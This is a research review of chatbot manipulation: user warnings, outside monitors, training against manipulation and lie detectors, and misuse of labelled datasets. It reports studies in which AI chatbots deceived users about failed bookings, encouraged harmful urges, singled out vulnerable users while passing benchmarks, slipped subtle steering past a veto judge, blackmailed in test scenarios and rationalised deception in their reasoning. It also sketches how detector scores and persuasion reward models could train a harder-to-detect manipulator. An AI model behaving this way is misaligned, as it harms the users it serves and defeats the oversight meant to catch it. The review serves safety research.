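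People without a warning accepted 71.7 percent of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7 percent for people who saw alerts they could dismiss. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbor. Half of the control group picked it, but only 13 percent of people with dismissible alerts did. Making people write a response to each alert did not help significantly, and neither did teaching them about the five patterns beforehand. But each group had only 30 people, so the experiment is weak evidence about which design is best.

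These alerts worked even though the classifier often made mistakes. In the group with dismissible alerts, it missed about one of the 10 scripted patterns per person and raised about four alerts on the 18 replies meant to be neutral, so about a third of its alerts were false. The test was easier than real use, because more than a third of the replies were manipulative and the classifier's prompt defined exactly the five patterns in the script. The study measured compliance only with the manipulative suggestions, so it does not show whether false alerts discouraged people from following good ones.

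The alerts changed people's behavior but did not make them better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they found suspicious, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and alerts did not increase flagging. *The ethics of psychological manipulation in adversarial conversational AI* (Aboshi, Thomas and Moshfeghi, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which people recognize a manipulative strategy and still fail to protect themselves. Asking users whether they noticed the manipulation is therefore a poor test of whether a warning works.

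### Warnings outside the laboratory

Studies of fraud offer some evidence from more realistic settings. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on blind and sighted people who received simulated scam calls. People heeded the warnings, but the test stopped at the scam's first step, pressing "one", so it didn't measure whether a warned person would go on to give away bank details. Even a warning from another person can fail later in a scam. *ScamGPT-J* (2024) cites cases in which bank staff could not talk customers out of paying probable scammers.

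It is also unclear how long protection lasts. The chatbot experiments each measured the effect of warnings in a single session. By contrast, *ShieldUp!* (2025), a randomized trial of a game that teaches people to spot scams, was designed to retest its 3,000 participants in India after 21 days. People may stop paying attention to a tag they see every day. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI-generated text, banners at the top of the page had the least influence, possibly because readers treated them as a routine part of the page. Some participants took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty.

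### Monitoring without the chatbot's cooperation

An outside monitor has to work from the conversation alone. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), who also worked on ChatbotManip, tried to detect covert selling this way. They had a language model write 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one without being asked, or recommended nothing. The simulated users ranged from children to elderly people, and half of the conversations used one of 11 sales tactics, such as flattery or pressure. Two annotators checked that each conversation matched its prompt.

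GPT-4 classified 65.4 percent of the conversations correctly from definitions alone and 86.4 percent when the prompt included one example of each type. A small model trained on the dataset reached 78.6 percent, and at about 400 megabytes it could run on the user's own device. Guessing would score about 33 percent. These results are promising, but the task is easier than detecting whether a chatbot is manipulating someone, because a reader can usually see whether the user asked for a recommendation. The small model was also trained and tested on conversations from the same generator, and a real sales chatbot may be less obvious.

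*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies company website chatbots that are given instructions customers can't see. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

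Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained small classifiers to distinguish ordinary sales talk from replies that exploit something the customer has disclosed. The best classifier was right 79 percent of the time from the reply alone and 83 percent with the customer's message as well. Language models prompted as judges averaged at most 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The trained classifiers also worked on replies from GPT and Gemini models that were not in the training data.

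The classifiers missed more exploitation when the customer had disclosed a real vulnerability than when the customer had said the opposite, for example that money was no issue. For the open models, they missed 15 to 29 percent of cases with a disclosed vulnerability and 8 to 16 percent of the others. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because comforting a worried customer and exploiting the worry use many of the same words. A monitor would therefore be least reliable for the people who most need its warnings.

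The other weakness is that the classifiers could rarely tell whether the company was behind the pressure if it had told the chatbot to hide its goal. Given a company-directed reply and one without a hidden goal, they ranked the company-directed reply higher 53 to 61 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and two human annotators did little better. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the score to 84 percent for models not seen in training, but a company could find a new way to hide its goal. A monitor can therefore often point out that a reply is using someone's money worries to sell them something, but it is much less able to reveal the intent behind the reply. Disclosing that intent halved the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

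### Who would run the monitor?

The company that runs a chatbot is best placed to give accurate warnings, because it knows the chatbot's instructions and may be able to read the model's plan, as DISARM did. But it also has the least reason to give them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's intent made people support stronger penalties against the campaign behind it, and they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms hosting these chatbots require companies to register their commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up a goal instead of inferring it.

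A browser extension or a consumer protection agency would be more independent, but it would have to read private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 percent of people called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A classifier on the user's own device would keep them private, but AI Watchdog's classifier ran on the researchers' server. The small King's College London model was about eight points less accurate than GPT-4 on covert selling. An agency could instead pose as a customer or use transcripts that people send in with complaints.

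### The costs of warnings

Outside an experiment, manipulation is probably rare enough that most of a classifier's warnings would be false, and false warnings can make people's decisions worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a live fact-checking monitor helped people overall, but its mistakes steered some of them away from accurate information.

These studies found little evidence that warnings make people distrust AI in general. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after people learned what the chatbot had been doing. The warned group's trust fell further on only one of four questions, which asked whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind.

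Warnings can also encourage too much trust. Smith and colleagues point out that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when it might be better to leave. A missing tag could be just as misleading if users take it to mean that a reply is honest. Smith and colleagues also cite research on human advisers in which disclosing a conflict of interest made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

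A false accusation of manipulation can harm a partner or colleague much more than a chatbot. People already use ChatGPT to decode texts and settle arguments with partners (Khalifa, 2026, *AI Knows All Our Relationship Problems. Is That an Issue?*, Marie Claire UK). GPT-5 Chat flagged four in five of the harmless film dialogues, which are probably more like quarrels than small talk. A tool that looks for guilt-tripping in a pasted argument would therefore probably make many mistakes.

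The person who pastes messages into the tool chooses which ones to include and supplies the background, while the person they accuse cannot respond. A general chatbot that tends to agree with its user may confirm the user's suspicion, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a warning label would not undo this effect. None of the 12 people who tried the DISARM prototype rejected a tag outright, and several said the tags matched what they had already sensed. That made the tags useful when they came from the chatbot's own plan, but someone who already suspects a partner might accept a false tag just as easily.

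## What happens when a manipulation detector is used to train a model?

In the closest experiments, training with a detector reduced obvious manipulation but sometimes left a subtler kind in its place. No published study appears to have trained a chatbot against a classifier built from *MentalManip* or a similar dataset, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with general harm judges and lie detectors.

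Before these datasets existed, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Alignment of Language Agents* that training on human preferences might penalize manipulative language. They noted that this requires raters who don't fall for the manipulation themselves. If a companion app makes a user feel guilty about leaving, for example, the user may rate it highly as a result. Kenton and colleagues tentatively proposed having one person talk to the chatbot and another rate the conversation.

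A classifier could serve as the second person, since it reads the transcript without having taken part in the conversation. How well this works depends on what manipulation the classifier misses.

### Training a chatbot on user approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. A second language model, usually a copy of that model, rated each conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

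The researchers trained the chatbot using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000 different opening situations in four kinds of environment.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the simulated user rates highly | What the chatbot learned |
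|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The conversation after trying it, because the simulated user enjoys it | To play down the risks so that the user tries it |
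| Political questions | Asks about a political issue and hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

The original model almost never behaved like this, except in some of the advice conversations. The training method relied on random variation in the chatbot's replies rather than searching for manipulation, and the ratings favored the more manipulative ones. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

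### Targeting the vulnerable 2 percent

Williams and colleagues also tried mixed populations of simulated users, since not every therapy user would realistically reward encouragement. Most of these users rated good advice highly, while a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", rated encouragement highly. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

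Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable group shrank.

The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version with an even mix of users, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to tell them apart by color. In another version the opening situations were identical, so the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

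Targeting like this is hard for an auditor to find. After training with 2 percent gameable users, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. An auditor who ran a manipulation classifier on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the targeting too, because the few extra flags would be hard to distinguish from false alarms.

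### The four vetoes

Williams and colleagues then tried to keep manipulative conversations out of the training data. After each round, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and vetoed, or filtered out, the ones it considered harmful. The researchers tried four designs:

- The normal veto asked whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful.
- The constitution veto asked the same question but included a list of principles in the prompt.
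- The five-point veto rated harm from 1 to 5 and discarded any conversation that scored above 2.
- Negative training used the normal veto's prompt but kept the flagged conversations as thumbs-down examples.

Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no design was best in every environment. The five-point scale and negative training each had advantages, but using both did not combine those advantages.

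The most worrying result came from the booking environment. With a veto, the chatbot stopped saying that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users would have discovered the lie when they arrived without a ticket, but they might never notice the steering. This happened even though the judge could see that the booking tool had failed and its prompt explained that hiding errors from the user counts as deception.

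Williams and colleagues examined the conversations that got past the judge and found that its vetoes had failed in different ways. In the booking and advice environments, the judge did not recognize subtle steering, and many manipulative conversations therefore stayed in the training data. Carroll and colleagues had warned in 2023 that manipulation is hard to filter out of training text because subtle cases are hard to recognize.

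In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. A likely explanation is that users gave higher ratings to the more encouraging of the remaining replies. The chatbot could have learned from these borderline cases that more encouragement earns more approval, and then gone further than any example it trained on. If so, even a judge that caught every harmful conversation would not have prevented this.

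Filtering a dataset once seems safer than using a penalty, because the model never receives the classifier's score. But here the filter ran in every round while user approval remained the reward, so each round favored whatever manipulation the judge missed.

### Safety data and the chatbot's reasoning

The researchers also mixed general safety data into each round of training, using two public collections of human preferences about harmful replies. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training examples. However, it improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

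Written reasoning did not help much in spotting the problem either. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot reason before replying, although its training had never involved written reasoning. It almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, sometimes while planning to deceive the user. Judges that infer a model's intent from its reasoning, as those in *CogManip* do, could easily be misled by such justifications.

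### Would a manipulation classifier have done better?

These results come from models that were small by 2024 standards and are far weaker than today's. The users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and the harmful actions in the advice environment always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and their results are weak evidence of how often it does. The veto judge was also a small model, and it was asked a general question about harm rather than trained to recognize manipulative tactics.

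More specific questions may help. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often the trained chatbot steered users away from booking, so the model could apparently recognize the steering when asked about it directly. A taxonomy gives a judge such questions, but only if it includes the right tactic. An annotator using the *MentalManip* list might label the remark about the weather "persuasion or seduction", or see nothing wrong with it.

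Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier on the majority version of *MentalManip*, and it caught 87.5 percent of the manipulative dialogues in the test set. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about 59 percent of the harmless ones. If it were used to reject training examples, it would discard more than half of the harmless ones at that rate. It might do better or worse on chatbot replies, which look little like the film scripts in the dataset.

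No published work comes very close to training a model with a manipulation detector. One of the nearest examples, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), describes training a model on the choices of a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, which picks the better of two replies. A developer could swap in a manipulation classifier without changing anything else, but manipulation, unlike toxic language, is often hard to detect from the text alone.

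*Refine and Imitate* (2020) used a classifier of persuasion strategies to reward persuasion rather than penalize it. A model learning to persuade people earned 3 points for an acceptable reply in which the classifier found a persuasion strategy, such as an emotional appeal, and 2 points for one in which it found none.

### A worked example

A toy example with a penalty and invented numbers can reproduce the booking result. Suppose a chatbot has failed to book a flight. It can lie, nudge the user away from the trip, report the error honestly, or refuse to discuss bookings. Users give each reply an approval score and a detector gives it a manipulation score, both between 0 and 1. Training favors the reply with the highest value of approval − λ × detector score, where λ is the penalty's weight.

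| Reply | Approval | Detector score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0.9 | 0.95 | **0.90** | −0.05 | −1.95 | −3.85 |
| Subtle nudge | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | **0.60** | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Honest report | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.25** | 0.15 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

Without a penalty, the lie wins. At λ = 1 the penalty eliminates the lie, but the nudge takes its place, as it did in the booking experiment. Honesty wins only when λ is large enough to outweigh the nudge's extra approval:

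λ > (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.20 − 0.05) ≈ 2.7.

The numerator is how much more users like the nudge than the honest report, and the denominator is how much higher the detector scores the nudge for manipulation. In the companion app example at the start of this report, the detector missed the guilt trip and gave it the same score as the plain reply, so the denominator was zero and no value of λ could help.

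If λ is above 4, a refusal earns a higher reward than an honest report, because the detector assigns a small manipulation score to the honest report but not to the refusal. The developer therefore has to find a value between 2.7 and 4 without knowing these numbers in advance.

A better detector makes this much easier. If the detector scored the nudge above 0.45, the honest report would get the highest reward at λ = 1. If it scored the nudge at only 0.10, λ would have to exceed 8 for the honest report to beat the nudge, but by then the refusal would get a higher reward than either, so no value of λ would make the chatbot honest.

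False alarms matter more as λ grows. Suppose the detector mistakes an honest, sympathetic apology for emotional pressure and scores it 0.3. At λ = 3, the apology's reward after the penalty is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, well below the refusal's. A chatbot trained with a strong penalty and a detector prone to false alarms could learn to avoid sympathy altogether, which would make a companion app or a mental health service worse.

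Experiments outside manipulation have found that penalties can be too weak or too strong. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), which studied models that cheat on coding tasks, strong penalties from a cheating detector suppressed the cheating and weak ones did not. In *RLNVR* (2025), a model was penalized for several faults at once, such as repetition and echoing the prompt. Almost anything original could lower its reward, so it fell back on repeating familiar text. *RLNVR* cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and recommends that the combined penalty never exceed half of a typical reward. The booking example cannot follow that advice, because the smallest λ that produces honesty gives the lie a penalty of about 2.5, nearly three times its approval score.

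### When lie detectors make models honest

The evidence on lie detectors is more hopeful, because researchers have tested when training with them works. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the chatbot's instructions mention that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

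The setup imitates a company that cannot afford careful checking of every answer. Most of its raters are cheap and prefer the lie unless warned. The warning comes from a lie detector trained on the 5 percent of examples that careful raters have checked. The detector looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that go with lying, rather than reading the answer as a person would. The model earns 2 points for a lie that the detector misses and 1 for the truth, and loses 1 for a lie that the detector catches.

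Under these rewards, an undetected lie still earns the most. But a model that could not tell which of its lies would be detected would earn more on average by being honest, as long as the detector's recall *t* is above one third. Lying earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* on average, while honesty earns 1.

In practice, the detector had to be much better than that. The training method GRPO lets the model try several answers to each question and learn from the reward for each, so it can discover which kinds of lie are rewarded. Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85 percent of their answers when the detector's recall was below about 70 percent. When recall was 95 percent, a model trained the same way lied in 8 percent.

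Another method, DPO, trains on a fixed set of answer pairs that the model did not write. It tolerated imperfect detectors much better, with deception rates below 25 percent at realistic levels of recall. In one run, a model trained with a detector that had 82 percent recall lied 15 percent of the time. DPO doesn't score the model's own answers during training, so the model has little opportunity to tailor its lies to the detector.

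Training can also penalize the model for drifting from its honest starting point. With GRPO and a detector recall of about 70 percent, strengthening this penalty brought deception down toward zero. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90 percent, a training method that limits exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from a trusted model, and a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. Optimizing against a detector can weaken it as a monitor, so the one used in training can't do this check alone.

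Today's manipulation detectors fall well short of these conditions. The lie detector caught about 91 percent of lies while flagging only 1 percent of truthful answers, whereas GPT-5.4 missed more than a quarter of the replies with a hidden aim and flagged a tenth of those without one.

The lies were also unusually clear, since each one contradicted a fact in the chatbot's instructions. It is usually harder to tell whether a sympathetic reply manipulates a worried user. Cundy and Gleave tested only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters that already had some training in honesty. They are unsure whether the results would hold for larger models, partly because developers now tend to use a much weaker penalty for departing from the original model.

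### Measuring a failure in several ways

Training can easily satisfy a single detector without fixing the underlying problem, but satisfying several different measures that way is harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including sycophancy and deception but not manipulation. For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero.

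For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on an additional test benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods also generally did better in simulated conversations of up to five turns with an auditing model, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

The improvements were partial. In two runs on sycophancy, probably the closest of the ten failures to manipulation, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, as in the booking experiment, where training for user approval kept counteracting efforts to reduce manipulation.

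A developer could apply this approach to manipulation by combining datasets with different taxonomies and sources, such as *ChatbotManip*, PUPPET and the farewell categories for companion apps, and holding one back for testing. The datasets may still share a blind spot. If none of them has a label for steering people with selected truths, a method could improve scores on all of them without changing that kind of influence. The DeepMind experiment also suggests that a model might score lower for manipulative tactics and still shift people's views just as far.

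### Training on reasons

Another approach is to teach a model why manipulation is wrong instead of scoring its replies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, addresses a related failure in older Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a fictional scenario gave them a motive. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of test cases.

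The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and used an LLM judge to keep only the responses in which the model behaved well. This works like a veto, but without a competing reward for user approval. Training on about 10,000 filtered responses reduced misbehavior only to 15 percent. Filtering with the company's own reward model worked even less well.

Next, they added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics while writing its responses, then removed the instructions before training. Training on the resulting examples, which showed the same good behavior along with the model's reasons for it, reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent. So a judge that checks only for the absence of bad behavior can approve examples that teach very little.

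Even the better examples were flawed because they resembled the test. Training on such scenarios lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Training was more successful with conversations that looked nothing like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the chatbot gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, and leaving out the step in which Claude revised each response to fit its written principles raised the misbehavior rate to 19 percent.

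For manipulation, such a dataset might include a user who wants to make her brother feel guilty so that he will lend her money. The chatbot would help her ask him openly and would explain why he should be free to say no. A manipulation classifier would not need to score the replies, although its taxonomy could help in choosing which situations to cover.

It is unclear how well this would work for a chatbot under constant pressure to please its users. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training was meant to make the model harmless. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from exploiting a reward that encourages bad behavior. Blackmail in a fictional office is also much easier to recognize than a chatbot sounding slightly needy when a user says goodbye.

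### User ratings as a competing signal

In the worked example, approval matters as much as the detector, and there is evidence from real users that approval can favor harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

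This differs from manipulation because users often asked for what they got, and the most common way of distorting their view of reality was to agree with them too enthusiastically. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The researchers then analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. They also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, so it did not reliably discourage disempowerment.

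This evidence is limited because few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked or how the user would have rated a better one. But the pattern held across every subject the researchers checked, so it is less likely to arise just because people give higher ratings when they discuss personal matters.

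Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 conversation in 300. This is less than the 2 percent of users who were gameable in the therapy experiment, and not all vulnerable people would reward manipulation. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of these, enough for a model to learn from if the service trained it on user ratings.

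A developer can therefore reduce the pressure to manipulate by changing the ratings as well as by adding a detector. Suppose the people in the booking example gave their ratings a week later, after learning that the booking had failed. Approval might fall to 0.1 for the lie and 0.3 for the nudge, while the honest report kept its 0.4. The honest report would then score highest without a penalty. If approval for the nudge fell only to 0.5, a penalty would still be needed, but λ would need to exceed about 0.7 instead of 2.7.

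Later ratings help only if users eventually discover what happened. Some Claude users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and a few said the words had not felt like their own. But most of those who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed still held it at the end of the conversation, and they would probably have given Claude a good rating a week later too. Kenton and colleagues' separate evaluator, which can be a person or a classifier, is more useful in such cases because its rating does not depend on the user finding out.

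## Can the same data be used to build a more manipulative system?

It can, but examples labeled with manipulation tactics seem to add little to what a language model can already do when told to manipulate. Records of how much people's beliefs changed are more useful for this, and researchers have already used them to make chatbots more persuasive.

### What the datasets' authors say about misuse

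Wang and colleagues designed the *MentalManip* dataset for detecting and classifying manipulation, but when they released it, they warned that it could help someone build "automated chatbot systems that employ manipulative language for unethical purposes like scams". They say addressing such risks is crucial but don't propose a way to do it, and anyone can download the dataset.

Contro and colleagues call their work dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. They worry that someone could train a more sophisticated manipulator on *ChatbotManip*, though they think the dataset is too small for this. They also worry that malicious developers will build manipulative models that detectors miss. They think the benefits of better detection outweigh both risks.

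The small size of these datasets seems to give only partial protection against this misuse. A few hundred conversations are probably too few to teach a large model a new skill, but they were enough for Contro and colleagues to train a small classifier that did about as well on average as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning needs only a score to optimize, which such a classifier can provide.

The ethics statement for PUPPET mostly concerns the participants. Shen and colleagues describe their aim as protective and do not consider whether someone could misuse the data, even though PUPPET is the only one of the three datasets that records what people believed before and after each conversation.

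Sabour, Liu and colleagues published the prompts behind their manipulative chatbots in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). They accept that this may help malicious actors, but argue that other researchers need the prompts to reproduce the work. They also argue that the main danger is a chatbot's hidden objective, because adding sophisticated strategies had little further effect. They share their participants' data only on request.

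### Giving a model a list of tactics

Experiments can test whether a list of tactics makes a chatbot much more manipulative. In *ChatbotManip*, annotators saw manipulation nearly as often when the prompt asked the chatbot only to be persuasive (75 percent of conversations) as when it defined a tactic to use (84 percent). GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B behaved similarly when told to persuade, except that Llama used fear less.

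The definitions affected which tactic appeared. Annotators recognized the requested tactic in 61 to 92 percent of conversations, with emotional blackmail the lowest and gaslighting the highest. But they were judging how the text reads, and a language model wrote the user's lines, so the ratings cannot show whether naming a tactic makes a chatbot better at changing minds.

Sabour and colleagues tested this on 233 people. Each person considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the chatbot was neutral, one secretly pushed a harmful option, and one did the same with a list of psychological strategies to use. The table gives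 the percentage of decisions that changed in each direction.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward a harmful option, purchases | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Toward a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Toward the good option, purchases | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Toward the good option, emotional problems | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

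The abstract gives different figures for harmful changes in purchases, 35.8 percent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent with the one that had a hidden aim. Either way, the list of strategies made almost no difference.

However, besides its hidden aim, the second chatbot received each person's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows that a list adds little for a chatbot that is already looking for weaknesses. Each group had only about 40 people, too few to rule out a difference of ten points.

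The ratings were also more mixed than the decisions. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the hidden aim alone raised people's ratings of the pushed purchase by 0.48 standard deviations, and adding the strategies brought the increase to 0.68. For emotional problems, the hidden aim alone had the larger effect, at 0.56 compared with 0.34 when the strategies were added. In the purchase conversations, 29 percent of people who faced the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those who faced only the hidden aim. The groups were small, so this difference could be chance, but explicit tactics may be easier to notice.

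When GPT-4o was given the list of strategies, it mostly chose the pleasant ones. "Pleasure induction", which works through positive emotions, accounted for 46 percent of its strategy use in the emotional conversations and 30 percent in the purchase ones, while guilt trips never exceeded about 5 percent. None of the seven tactics in *ChatbotManip* covers pleasure induction.

Larger studies also found that lists of tactics add little. In the Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, models given a list of manipulative cues did significantly better than models given only a covert goal in just three of 12 comparisons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the political views of 76,977 UK adults. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions.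 Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

Taxonomies probably add little because models can already describe the tactics in them. The *MentalManip* techniques draw on a popular psychology book, and the ones in *ChatbotManip* come from a free online encyclopedia. Evidence that a tactic works would be more useful to a manipulator. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. A companion app company could learn that from the results without labeling anything with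 the six categories.

### Training on the labeled examples

Another way to misuse a dataset is to fine-tune a model on its manipulative conversations. *MentalManip* is poor material for this because its film dialogues average six or seven lines, and its labels mark attempts at manipulation, not whether the attempts succeeded. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models wrote the *ChatbotManip* conversations on request, so training on them would teach a capable model something it can already do.

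Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which are much better training data than film dialogue. The trained models were only 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that chance could explain, though their claims were 4.9 percentage points more accurate. Training a model to imitate film characters is therefore unlikely to make it much more persuasive.

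A scammer might fine-tune a model on manipulative examples to make it more willing to manipulate, rather than better at it. Developers train chatbots to refuse some harmful requests, and the fine-tuning might weaken that training. The studies of these datasets don't test this, but refusals seem to have been a small obstacle anyway, since the models in *ChatbotManip* and in Sabour and colleagues' experiment generally did what their prompts asked.

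### Rewarding what a classifier flags

A developer could also reward a chatbot for text that a manipulation classifier flags, much as *Refine and Imitate* rewarded persuasion strategies. Many of these classifiers mistake rudeness for manipulation, so the chatbot might become rude instead. Goodhart's law would then hinder the developer, because the chatbot's score would rise without it gaining much influence.

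A simple calculation shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose a program drafts *n* replies and sends the one with the highest score. If scores and effects both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in influence is

gain = *r* × σ × *mₙ*,

where *r* is the correlation between score and influence, σ is how much the drafts differ in influence, and *mₙ* is the average highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 12 drafts, *mₙ* is about 1.63. In PUPPET, the correlation between the *MentalManip* prompt's answers and belief shift was unlikely to be much above 0.04, which gives a gain of 0.07σ. The models that predicted belief shift directly had correlations of about 0.4, which gives 0.65σ, or ten times as much.

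The real ratio is probably smaller. The PUPPET correlations compare different people's conversations, and the predictors received each person's starting rating, which doesn't help in choosing between replies to the same person. Even so, choosing replies by a score that barely correlates with influence can do little to increase influence.

A tactic score could still be useful to a harasser, who might want a chatbot that threatens and belittles people whether or not it changes their minds.

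A more careful manipulator would still subtract the classifier's score, *s*. If *R* measures influence over people instead of their approval, training on *R* − λ*s* favors influence that the classifier misses, producing the detection-evading model that Contro and colleagues worry about. Williams and colleagues accidentally produced a mild version of this when their filter removed a booking chatbot's lies but left its subtle steering. The classifier doesn't add persuasive skill here, but the manipulator can use it to learn which attempts a similar monitor would catch.

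### Rewarding changes in belief

A score built from people's reactions can make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with political statements before and after each conversation. They used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a reward model that predicts, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion will move. They had other models draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

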